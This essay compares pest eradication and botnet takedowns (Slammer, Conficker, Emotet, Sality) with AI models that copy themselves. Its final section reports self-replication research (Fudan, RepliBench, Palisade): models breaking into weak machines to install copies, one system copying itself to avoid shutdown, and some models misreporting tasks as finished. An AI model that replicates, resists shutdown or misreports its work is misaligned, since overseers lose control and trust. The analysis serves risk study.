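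A search probably could not have caught those 60 to 80 rats. In 2004, researchers in New Zealand released one radio-collared rat on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares and tried to catch it with traps, bait and dogs. Catching it took 18 weeks, and by then the rat had swum 400 metres to another island. Henderson is about 450 times larger than the island where the rat was released.

Managers commonly wait about two years after baiting before they judge the result, because any rats that survived will have bred by then and a larger population is easier to detect. It will also be too large to remove by hunting down individuals, so the only remedy is to start the eradication again. Waiting is reasonable with rats because two years of regrowth adds little to the damage they have already done to an island, but it would be disastrous with anything that doubled daily.

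### Screwworms and the sterile-insect method

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, including people. The larvae eat the surrounding flesh, and an untreated animal can die within two weeks. People could not find every fly, but in the 1930s the American entomologist Edward Knipling realised that sterile males could find the wild females wherever they were. Female screwworms normally mate only once, and a female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch. A factory can therefore rear flies by the million, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft.

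Knipling illustrated the effect with a table. It starts with 1,000,000 wild insects that would multiply fivefold each generation if left alone, and assumes that managers release 9,000,000 sterile ones per generation. In the first round, wild insects make up one tenth of the total, so only one mating in ten is fertile. The next generation is 1,000,000 × 5 × 0.1, or 500,000, and the next 9,000,000 sterile insects outnumber it 18 to one. The last column shows the effect of an insecticide that kills 90 per cent of each generation.

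| Generation | Wild insects with sterile releases | Share of matings that are fertile | Wild insects with a 90% kill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 5.3% | 500,000 |
| 2 | 131,600 | 1.4% | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 0.1% | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.0006% | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 31,250 |

The insecticide and the sterile releases both halve the population in the first generation. The insecticide keeps halving it each generation and takes 20 generations to get below one insect. The sterile releases become more effective as the population falls, because the same number of sterile insects competes with fewer wild ones. With hunting and trapping, each remaining animal takes more effort to remove than the one before, as happened with the goats on Raoul Island.

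Sterile releases fail when the wild population is too large. If N is the number of wild insects and S the number of sterile ones, the next generation is 5N × N/(N + S), so the population shrinks only if S is more than four times N. With 9,000,000 sterile insects, the wild population must therefore be below 2,250,000. If it were 3,000,000, it would grow to 3,750,000 and then to about 5,500,000 despite the same releases. Sterile males also tend to compete poorly. If each were only a fifth as successful as a wild male, the threshold would fall to 450,000, and even the original population of 1,000,000 would grow. Managers usually treat wounds or wait for cold weather to reduce the population before relying on releases.

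The method also fails against females that have already mated when they arrive, so it needs isolation. It first succeeded fully in 1954 on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, and then in Florida in 1959. Texas was harder because flies kept arriving from Mexico and causing outbreaks. The United States recorded about 95,000 cases in 1972 alone. The solution was to push it south, country by country, until Panama declared itself free of the fly in 2006. The land there is narrow, so a permanent barrier of sterile flies along the Colombian border cost only about $15 million a year.

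The barrier held for more than 15 years. Then Panama, which had averaged about 25 cases a year, recorded more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly moved north through Central America and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. Nobody has established the cause, but the illegal cattle trade is a leading explanation, since a truck can carry an infested animal further in a day than flies would spread in months.

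By the time the screwworm returned, the capacity to produce sterile flies had fallen. A factory in southern Mexico could produce about 500 million a week during the earlier campaign, but it closed after the screwworm was gone. That left a plant in Panama with a capacity of around 100 million a week, enough for a narrow border but not for a subcontinent. In August 2025 the US government announced a $750 million factory in Texas, designed to produce 300 million a week. Closing spare capacity saves money until the pest returns, but then the time needed to rebuild it adds to the delay in responding.

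The fly crossed into the United States before that capacity was ready. Officials reported the first case on 3 June 2026. By 22 June there were 15 cases in two states, all in domestic animals (Kite, 2026, *New World screwworm in Texas*). One of the June cases, in a three-week-old calf, shows how vulnerable young livestock are (CIDRAP, *Texas reports New World screwworm in 3-week-old calf*). By 25 June, Texas had activated its emergency operations centre and set up quarantine zones for livestock (Kite, 2026, *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands*). By 12 November the count had reached 128 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*), and four days later the fly was still spreading (News From The States, 2026, *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states*).

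Confirmed cases rose from 20 to 128 in 140 days, an average doubling time of seven and a half weeks. The rise was sharp in autumn, and the average measures growth in confirmed cases rather than in the number of flies. The June figures include no wild animals, but this is not very reassuring because nobody checks most deer for wounds the way ranchers check calves. Wildlife could be a refuge that the official count misses.

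The outbreak is still tiny compared with 1972, and the United States has eliminated screwworms before. But the original campaign took about half a century to clear the fly from Florida to Panama, and the fly spread most of the way back in three years.

The sterile-insect method depends on sexual reproduction. AI copies need no mates, so defenders cannot flood the population with sterile partners. A different countermeasure that also finds its own targets and becomes more effective as they grow scarce could still work against other replicators, but it would have to rely on something else that every copy must do.

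### Fire ants in the southern United States

The red imported fire ant arrived at the port of Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s, probably in a ship's cargo or ballast. It builds large mounds in fields and lawns and stings painfully. By the time Congress voted $2.4 million for an eradication programme in 1957, the ant had been spreading for more than two decades and occupied millions of hectares in several states.

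Aircraft first spread granules of heptachlor and dieldrin, two persistent insecticides, which killed birds, fish and livestock. In 1962 the programme switched to mirex, a slower poison mixed into bait that worker ants carried back to the queen. Mirex worked better, but residues turned up in wildlife and people, and the federal environmental agency ended its use in the late 1970s. By then the government had spent roughly $200 million on what the biologist E. O. Wilson called "the Vietnam of entomology", and the ant occupied several times as much land as at the start.

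The fire ant programme failed all the essential conditions. Aircraft treated the land in blocks, and newly mated queens flew in from neighbouring untreated land or arrived in soil around nursery plants. Some colonies never took the bait. The fire ants also recovered faster than the programme removed them, partly because the poison, mirex, killed native ants too, including species that compete with fire ants and attack their young queens. Fire ants are unusually good at colonising disturbed ground, so they were often the first to return to cleared land. In some places the treatment may have left them with a larger share of the habitat than before.

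Red imported fire ants can be eradicated. New Zealand found single nests at Auckland airport in 2001 and at the port of Napier in 2004, and removed both populations. It had effective baits and a small area to search. The American programme had to cover a region the size of a large country, which ants from neighbouring areas kept reinfesting, and by 1957 no realistic budget would have overcome those problems.

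### Size at discovery and the chance of success

The contrast between Napier and Alabama suggests that small infestations are much easier to eradicate. Records from many programmes support this, although they differ on how much size matters.

The best-known eradication figures are for weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn, in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002), examined 53 infestations that the Californian authorities had tried to eradicate. The authorities had eliminated 16 of the 22 that covered less than a hectare, about a third of those between one and 100 hectares, a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000, and none of the four larger than that. Some of the unfinished programmes may have succeeded later, so these rates are probably too low for the large infestations.

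If a roughly circular weed patch spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of its age, so a patch discovered at 100 hectares has been spreading ten times as long as one discovered at a single hectare. Its seeds have also had ten times as long to build up in the soil, where no search will find them.

The size of the infested area has only a weak effect on whether insects and other arthropods can be eradicated. In *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (2013), Tobin, Kean and colleagues compiled data on 672 eradication programmes from 91 countries. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78 per cent) succeeded. Each tenfold increase in infested area divided the odds of success by 1.3. If an infestation has the average 78 per cent chance of being eradicated, one ten times larger has a chance of about 73 per cent, and one a thousand times larger about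 62 per cent.

In the 141 eradication programmes with usable cost data, a tenfold larger area cost about 2.6 times as much. The fitted line gives about $560,000 for one square kilometre and $26 million for 10,000, in 2005 dollars. Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size, so underspending alone does not seem to explain the failures.

Detectability mattered far more than the size of the infested area. The odds of success were 8.1 times higher for species that people could detect easily, typically because a trap baited with the species' own scent would attract them. A programme with a 50 per cent chance against a hard-to-find insect would have an 89 per cent chance against an easily detected one. To improve the odds as much, the infested area would have to be roughly 100 million times smaller, or more than 100,000 times smaller if the effect of area is at the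 upper end of its statistical uncertainty. Beetles and other insects that feed inside wood were the hardest group to eradicate, and they are also among the hardest to see.

Bomford and O'Brien listed detection at low density as merely desirable. Tobin and colleagues' figures suggest that it matters more than that, at least when managers must find the pest to kill it. The figures need some caution, because agencies publicise their successes more readily than their failures. Governments also probably attempt large eradications only when they have unusually good tools, which would make area look less important than it is. The finding that targeted traps beat other detection methods disappeared when the researchers left out the two most common target species, the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly.

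The success rate dropped more steeply in European programmes against pests and diseases of trees and shrubs. Authorities eradicated every organism that was still confined to the plants or timber that had brought it in. They eradicated only half of the insects and other arthropods that had established themselves outside, and the success rate fell abruptly when the infested area exceeded 100 hectares. For disease-causing organisms, the drop came at about ten hectares.

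Evidence on speed is less consistent. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, found that success was likely when a campaign started within about four years of the organism's arrival or detection, and unlikely after that. But the same group's earlier analysis, of 136 campaigns instead of 173, found no significant effect of reaction time. In four years, a fly with ten generations a year goes through 40 generations, while a shrub that takes five years to flower does not complete one. Generations elapsed would therefore probably be a better measure than years, but campaigns rarely record them.

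Weed eradication can fail even when the recorded infestation is small. Howell (2012), in *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, reviewed 111 programmes run by New Zealand's conservation department. Only four had removed every known plant. All four covered less than a hectare, but many others of that size had not succeeded. A major problem in the programmes the department abandoned was that staff had misjudged how far the weed extended, so plants outside the known infestation went on seeding.

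## Slammer, Conficker and Emotet: worms and botnet takedowns

A computer worm can infect nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone understands the first alert, whereas people who manage weeds and rats have months or years to correct a mistake.

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without human help. The name dates from 1982, when two researchers at Xerox used it for harmless programs that moved around a local network doing maintenance. A computer virus, in the strict sense, spreads only when somebody takes an action such as opening an infected file. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that worms therefore typically spread many orders of magnitude faster than viruses, although people remove both at roughly the same rate.

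Infected computers often become part of a botnet, a group of machines that somebody else controls remotely. In a typical botnet, the machines contact command servers, which the controllers use to send out instructions and new software. A botnet can contain millions of infected machines but have no more than a few hundred command servers. Police can cut off instructions to the whole botnet by seizing these servers, without having to find the infected machines.

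### Slammer: 75,000 machines in minutes

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers running a Microsoft database program if their owners had not installed an update released the previous year. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, faster than with any earlier worm.

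*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer study by the same researchers, reports at least 75,000 infected machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings (2^16 is 65,536), or a little over two minutes at 8.5 seconds each. The worm took somewhat longer, reaching 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, because its own traffic slowed it down. Each copy contacted random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, and after about three minutes the copies together were trying more than 55 million addresses a second. This filled many networks, so new copies had to compete with old ones for the same connections. Copies also kept contacting machines that were already infected. Exponential growth gave way to an S-shaped curve, as it always does, but too late to protect most of the vulnerable machines.

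Slammer did its damage through network traffic alone, as the worm carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

Within an hour, network staff at many sites had blocked the worm's traffic. That was quick by human standards, but an hour is more than 420 times Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, and the worm had run out of machines to infect long before then. The filters relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its traffic had a distinctive form and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

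Slammer was also easy to notice because it kept searching for new machines to infect. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had stopped searching after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A replicator that spread as widely and then stopped searching would have left 75,000 dormant copies.

A longer doubling time doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The Code Red worm of July 2001 doubled every 37 minutes, about 260 times more slowly than Slammer, and infected almost 360,000 machines in about 14 hours. Administrators protected parts of the internet by hand but did not stop the worm. Owners took sixteen days to patch most of the infected machines.

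Slammer spread so fast in large part because the whole program was only 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. An AI model with 376 gigabytes of weights would be a billion times larger, so it could not spread nearly as fast.

### The reaction time that containment would need

For *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines. They used one of the simplest models in epidemiology. If i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, that share grows at the rate

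β × i × (1 − i),

where β (beta) is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The factor 1 − i, the share that is still uninfected, produces the S-shaped curve. With the settings for Code Red, β works out at about three machines an hour, or one every 20 minutes.

The researchers compared two defences. With a blacklist, everyone blocks traffic from a machine once somebody detects that it is infected. With a content filter, everyone blocks the worm itself, whichever machine sends it. They assumed at first that every computer on the internet took part, and they counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. To meet that standard, the blacklist had to react within 20 minutes of each infection, and the filter had to start within two hours of the outbreak.

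The 20-minute limit is equivalent to the condition for containing SARS, since a machine that stays connected for 20 minutes infects one other on average. If defenders take longer, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. The filter allows more time because one description of the worm blocks all its copies at once. That advantage disappears if the worm changes its code as it spreads. In the extreme case, every copy needs its own description, and the filter works no better than the blacklist.

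Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If a worm searches ten times as fast as Code Red, holding infections to a tenth of vulnerable machines requires a blacklist that reacts within three minutes or a filter that starts within 18 minutes. At a hundred times the speed, even a filter must start within two minutes. Slammer searched about 400 times as fast as the simulated Code Red but had roughly a fifth as many targets, so in this model it grows about 80 times as fast. A filter covering the entire internet would therefore have had to start within a little over two minutes. A blacklist would have had to cut off each infected machine within about 12 seconds, the average time a copy needed to find its next victim.

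No real defence covers every connection, so Moore, Shannon and colleagues repeated the simulations on a map of the internet from July 2001, when it consisted of about 11,600 separately run networks. They planned for outbreaks worse than 95 per cent of simulated runs, because a defence designed for the average case fails regularly. Filters that protected the customers of three quarters of the networks still let Code Red infect more than 25 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters inside the 40 best-connected networks, which a few dozen companies controlled, held it below 5 per cent because those networks carried nearly all the traffic between the others.

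Filters in the 100 best-connected networks blocked 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red could still spread quickly enough through the remaining 0.3 per cent to infect at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, even if the filters reacted in less than a second.

People therefore could not have responded to Slammer in time. An automatic system would have had to recognise the worm, warn the world's largest networks and start blocking within about two minutes, with almost no gaps. These estimates are for the internet of 2001, and the balance may have shifted towards defenders since then, because many more computers now update themselves and sit behind firewalls. Like those precautions, the measures with a real chance against Slammer had to be in place beforehand. Computers with the update installed were immune. If every computer had limited how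 quickly it contacted new addresses, a worm could have been slowed by up to a factor of ten without troubling most users. At best, Slammer would then have doubled every 85 seconds and taken about 23 minutes to reach 75,000 machines. That is still too fast for people to coordinate a response, but automatic defences would have had a chance.

### Conficker: cutting off the controller

Microsoft released an urgent Windows update on 23 October 2008. Four weeks later, a worm called Conficker began infecting computers that lacked the update and linking them into a botnet. The main account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

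Researchers noticed Conficker almost at once. On 20 November, one institute's monitoring system was detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour, most of them carrying older malware. By nine the next morning, it was detecting 115,000 an hour. The hourly count had doubled more than five times in 15 hours, so Conficker was doubling in under three hours. A coordinated response began only in late January 2009, about ten weeks later, and by then the worm was on millions of machines.

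Earlier botnets had relied on a few dozen fixed internet addresses, which security companies had learned to block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day. Its author or authors, who have not been publicly identified, needed to register only one of those names to send infected machines new instructions, while defenders had to block all 250 each day. Once researchers had analysed the program, however, they could calculate the same lists in advance.

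The Conficker Working Group, which did the blocking, consisted mostly of volunteers from Microsoft, security firms, universities and the organisations that administer domain names. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. The group registered the names before the worm's author could and pointed them at its own servers, a technique called sinkholing. This also let the group count infected machines as they connected.

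The author responded with a new version, Conficker C, which calculated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 national and general domains. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries before the new lists took effect on 1 April 2009. Most cooperated, and the group blocked every name on the first day. But by then nearly a million machines had moved to the new version, some of them because volunteers had failed to register two or three names in March (the review gives both figures).

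The longer lists probably helped the author less than they seemed to. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single missed name would have reached about 1 per cent of the machines. Some members of the group suspected the lists were a decoy meant to exhaust them. It mattered more that infected machines could now pass updates directly to each other. About a week after the group blocked all the names, the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it. The botnet did nothing on that scale again, and its controllers eventually abandoned it.

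### Why the machines stayed infected

Blocking the domain names kept the worm's author from using most of the botnet, but it did not stop the worm from copying itself. A year after the outbreak, between five and 13 million computers still carried the early versions. Asghari and colleagues used the group's sinkhole records to track infections in 62 countries and found that they typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the blocking began. Infections then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that rate of decline, a population of five million would take about 33 years to shrink to a single machine.

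Owners had little reason to act because Conficker used so little of a computer's capacity that most of them noticed nothing. It also disabled updates and blocked access to antivirus websites. Companies that had cleaned their networks were reinfected through employees' USB sticks, and people with pirated copies of Windows often avoided updates. Asghari and colleagues found that differences in software piracy and general technological development explained 78 per cent of the variation between countries in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows.

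Several governments and industry associations had set up national centres to warn infected users and help them clean their machines, but infections fell no faster in those countries than elsewhere. Such centres may still be useful, because internet providers may have ignored warnings about a botnet that no longer had a controller. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the messages and others soon caught the worm again. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions that Conficker needed, apparently because people who still had the worm were slower than average to replace their computers.

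The abandoned machines also posed a risk. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the addresses in records from a later botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in the Conficker data, or 6 per cent when they compared the lists day by day. Both figures are surprisingly high, given how few computers had either infection.

The working group's members reached a similar verdict. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 of them, and all but one considered the working group at least a qualified success at slowing the malware and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. They described the cleanup of infected machines with phrases such as "absolute failure". Their most common advice was to prepare for a long campaign from the start, because volunteers who worked nights and weekends had burned out. Some suggested hiring two or three people for the routine daily work.

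The claim of success needs caution because the members were judging their own work and the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard to regain control. Several interviewees thought a determined author would eventually have found a gap. Microsoft, a leading member of the group, later described the outcome as, from one perspective, "a partial win for the bad guys", since the infected computers remained open to remote control.

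### WannaCry's accidental off switch

Defenders against Conficker had to block hundreds of domain names a day, but registering a single one stopped WannaCry. That worm appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypting files on infected computers and demanding payment to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

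On each new machine, WannaCry first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the name in the program on the first day and registered it for about ten dollars. Copies of the worm around the world began to get an answer, and the outbreak collapsed. Hutchins had intended only to track infections and learned afterwards what the registration had done.

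The discovery was partly luck. Since Conficker, researchers had routinely registered worms' unclaimed domain names, but nobody could have counted on this worm's authors leaving an off switch in it. The switch did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted, and somebody had to keep the domain online, since dormant copies could become active again without it. Within days, other people had released versions without a working switch.

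### Emotet: regrowth after a complete removal

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and grew into a service for other criminals. Its operators emailed infected Word documents and sold access to the computers of people who opened them, often to gangs that then installed ransomware. Emotet could spread by itself inside an organisation's network, but it relied on people opening files to get in, so it was not strictly a worm.

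Emotet's operators ran several hundred command servers around the world, partly so that the botnet could survive the loss of some of them. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries jointly took over the network (Eurojust and Europol, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021) puts the number of captured servers at 700 or more. After the takeover, infected machines connected to police-controlled servers for instructions.

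On 25 April the police used the captured servers, through which criminals had controlled Emotet, to send infected machines a module that uninstalled it. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* attributes this operation to German investigators. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* says it wiped out the entire botnet. Most eradication campaigns against animals have not removed a population so quickly. The Conficker group had not been able to do the same because Conficker's author had used encryption to prevent anyone else from sending commands to that botnet.

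Emotet nevertheless came back nine and a half months after the takedown. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports new emails carrying it on 15 November 2021. Somebody still had the program and installed it on computers in another botnet, TrickBot, which Emotet had once helped to spread. Emotet did not regrow from overlooked machines, whereas the rats on Henderson Island regrew from a few dozen survivors. CISO MAG reproduced a count in which active Emotet command servers rose from eight to 14 in one day.

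TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when a group of companies disabled 94 per cent of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months, and by May 2021 TrickBot was the most common malware they tracked.

The police had met one of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication, since every infected machine that contacted the servers was at risk, but not the condition that no new individuals arrive. Two people had been arrested, but others could still have the program, and one stored copy was enough to start again. One copy of an AI model's weights would also be enough to restart it, if anyone had kept one.

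### How long takedowns last

Botnet operators have usually recovered within a year. Srizbi, an early example, sent much of the world's spam in 2008. When it lost its command servers late that year, the security firm FireEye registered the backup domain names that the infected machines were programmed to try next. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could not afford to keep registering new names and Srizbi's operators regained control. The Conficker group had that failure in mind when it asked for its domain registration fees to be waived.

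Botnets also returned after takedowns in 2025. In May, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that had infected some 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July, its operators were attacking about as many people as before. Police also disrupted DanaBot, another criminal botnet, in May, but a new version appeared in November.

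| Target | Date of action | What defenders took or blocked | Time until recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srizbi | Late 2008 | Command servers, then backup domain names | About two weeks |
| Conficker, early versions | February 2009 | 250 domain names a day | Author never regained full control |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | 94 per cent of core servers | Seven months or less |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Command servers, then the program on infected machines | Nine and a half months |
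| Lumma | May 2025 | About 2,300 domain names | About two months |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | Servers and domain names | About six months |

These times are rough because they depend on when researchers noticed a revival. A botnet that returns attracts more attention than one that disappears, so the table may make takedowns look less durable than they are. It also mixes Emotet's first reappearance with Lumma's return to full strength. Conficker is the exception, but its defenders had to keep blocking domain names every day, and its author seemed to have lost interest.

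Even a temporary takedown can be worthwhile. A few months without the botnet spare many people from fraud and ransomware, and its operators have to spend time and money rebuilding it. Defenders can also use the pause to clean infected machines and find the people responsible.

In June 2026, Europol and national police forces froze money and servers belonging to three criminal services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, and cleaned infected websites (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Days later, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that let criminals route their traffic through other people's devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). These operations are too recent to compare fairly with the Emotet takedown, since Emotet did not return for more than nine months.

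### Botnets without central servers

All these takedowns worked because the botnets depended on instructions from a few places, which let defenders disable machines even in countries where they had no authority. An AI model that copied itself might not have this weakness, because each copy could decide for itself what to do next.

Botnet operators can also make their networks harder to take down by having infected machines pass instructions to each other, as those with Conficker C could. Such a peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize.

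Sality, the longest-lived example, began to spread in 2003 or earlier. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to its peer-to-peer structure.

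On 31 August 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted the Sality botnet with the security company CrowdStrike and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation. Martin (2026) explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that they exploited its peer-to-peer design. Machines in such a network need a way to find each other, and defenders who understand how this works can insert themselves between the machines. CrowdStrike had to reverse-engineer the program in detail to do this, and one of its researchers called the operation the most complex takedown the company had ever carried out.

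The operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers, about 1.5 per cent of Sality's peak size. A peer-to-peer botnet can therefore be disabled as a whole, but its design can delay this for decades. As with Conficker, the computers remained infected after the botnet was disabled. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning them as the longer task, which had only just begun.

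## AI models that copy themselves to other computers

An AI model that copied itself might not need a botnet's command servers, but it would need far more of each computer's resources than a botnet program does.

### What a copy needs

A copied model needs two programs to act on a computer. One loads the model's weights and answers requests. The other, called a harness, turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, count a copy as successful only if both programs are running separately from the original.

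Suitable chips are harder to find than software. The weights have to fit in the memory of processors that can run them at a useful speed, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Qwen3.5-122B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and takes up about 119 gigabytes (GB). Air and colleagues ran it on two of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, each with 80 GB of memory. The pair costs $5 to $8 an hour to rent. At full load the two chips draw about 1.4 kilowatts, more than four times a typical British household's average consumption. That would stand out on a home electricity bill but go unnoticed in a data centre.

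Some agents avoid these demands by sending their requests to a model that a company runs elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents of this kind, built with open-source software such as OpenClaw, whose identity consists of a few text files. Copying those files takes a moment and needs no special chips, but the company can stop the copies from working by refusing their requests. An agent that carries its own weights doesn't depend on a company in this way, but it is much larger.

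### The Fudan tests and RepliBench

The first widely reported tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. Pan and colleagues gave two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, a harness and told each to create a running copy of itself on the local device. Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

The paper's title overstates what these tests showed. The models already had full access to a machine with eight powerful chips, so they did not have to find, break into or pay for a computer. They only had to identify the files and programs that made them up and start a second set. Even this sometimes went wrong. In some trials the Llama system started a dummy server in place of the copy's model, and in one failed trial a system ended itself by shutting down its own model server. The paper also describes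 a system that copied itself to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had added code that told it to do so when a shutdown signal arrived.

The same group reported further trials in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). According to Air and colleagues, a model with only 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 per cent of these, again with direct access to the target machine.

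In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, which divides replication into four capabilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running without people regaining control. It tests these separately with 20 families of tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families.

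Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simulated identity check, and had trouble getting past realistic protections on model weights or setting up copies that would last. AISI expected better image generators to help models with the identity check soon.

The benchmark gives stronger evidence when models fail than when they pass. A model that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate in the real world, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Failures also need careful interpretation, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, and others identified the test environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

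Air and colleagues cite AISI figures in which measured replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together. In more than 1,000 runs, they instructed models to break into another computer, install a working copy there and check that it answered requests.

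The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw, lacked the defences companies normally use, and stored login details that real websites rarely expose. The model's instructions also specified which machine to attack. The success rates below are for the first target.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
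| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well a capable model can do the work, which helps predict what downloadable models will soon be able to do. They don't show that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer.

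Claude's improvement over nine months came from copying the model more reliably after gaining control of the target. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 and produced 29. Most of the earlier failures happened during the transfer of the weights or the startup of the new model.

Copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.5-122B from a successful copy and gave it a second target, and it copied itself there in 9 per cent of runs. Starting from the second target, it copied itself to a third in 6 per cent. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three steps, but a real copy could keep trying. In a separate test with Qwen3.6-27B, a single instruction started a chain that ran from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India.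 The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step. Across the experiments, each copying took between 30 and 60 minutes.

Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from the measured times and success rates. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the version based on Opus 4.6 reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes 13.7 doublings, so the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes.

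Palisade describes the result as an upper limit. It depends on several generous assumptions:

- The supply of vulnerable machines never runs out, and every one is as weakly defended as those in the experiment.
- Every machine has suitable chips and enough disk space, and the copies know where to find it.
- Network connections don't slow down as thousands of copies send their weights at once.
- Nobody repairs, disconnects or switches off a machine during the 12 hours.
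- Every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, although the model that Opus actually installed was Qwen, which succeeded far less often.

The first two assumptions would fail within a day. The simulated population would reach 169 million copies after 24 hours, and if each copy needed two H100s, running them all would take far more H100s than exist.

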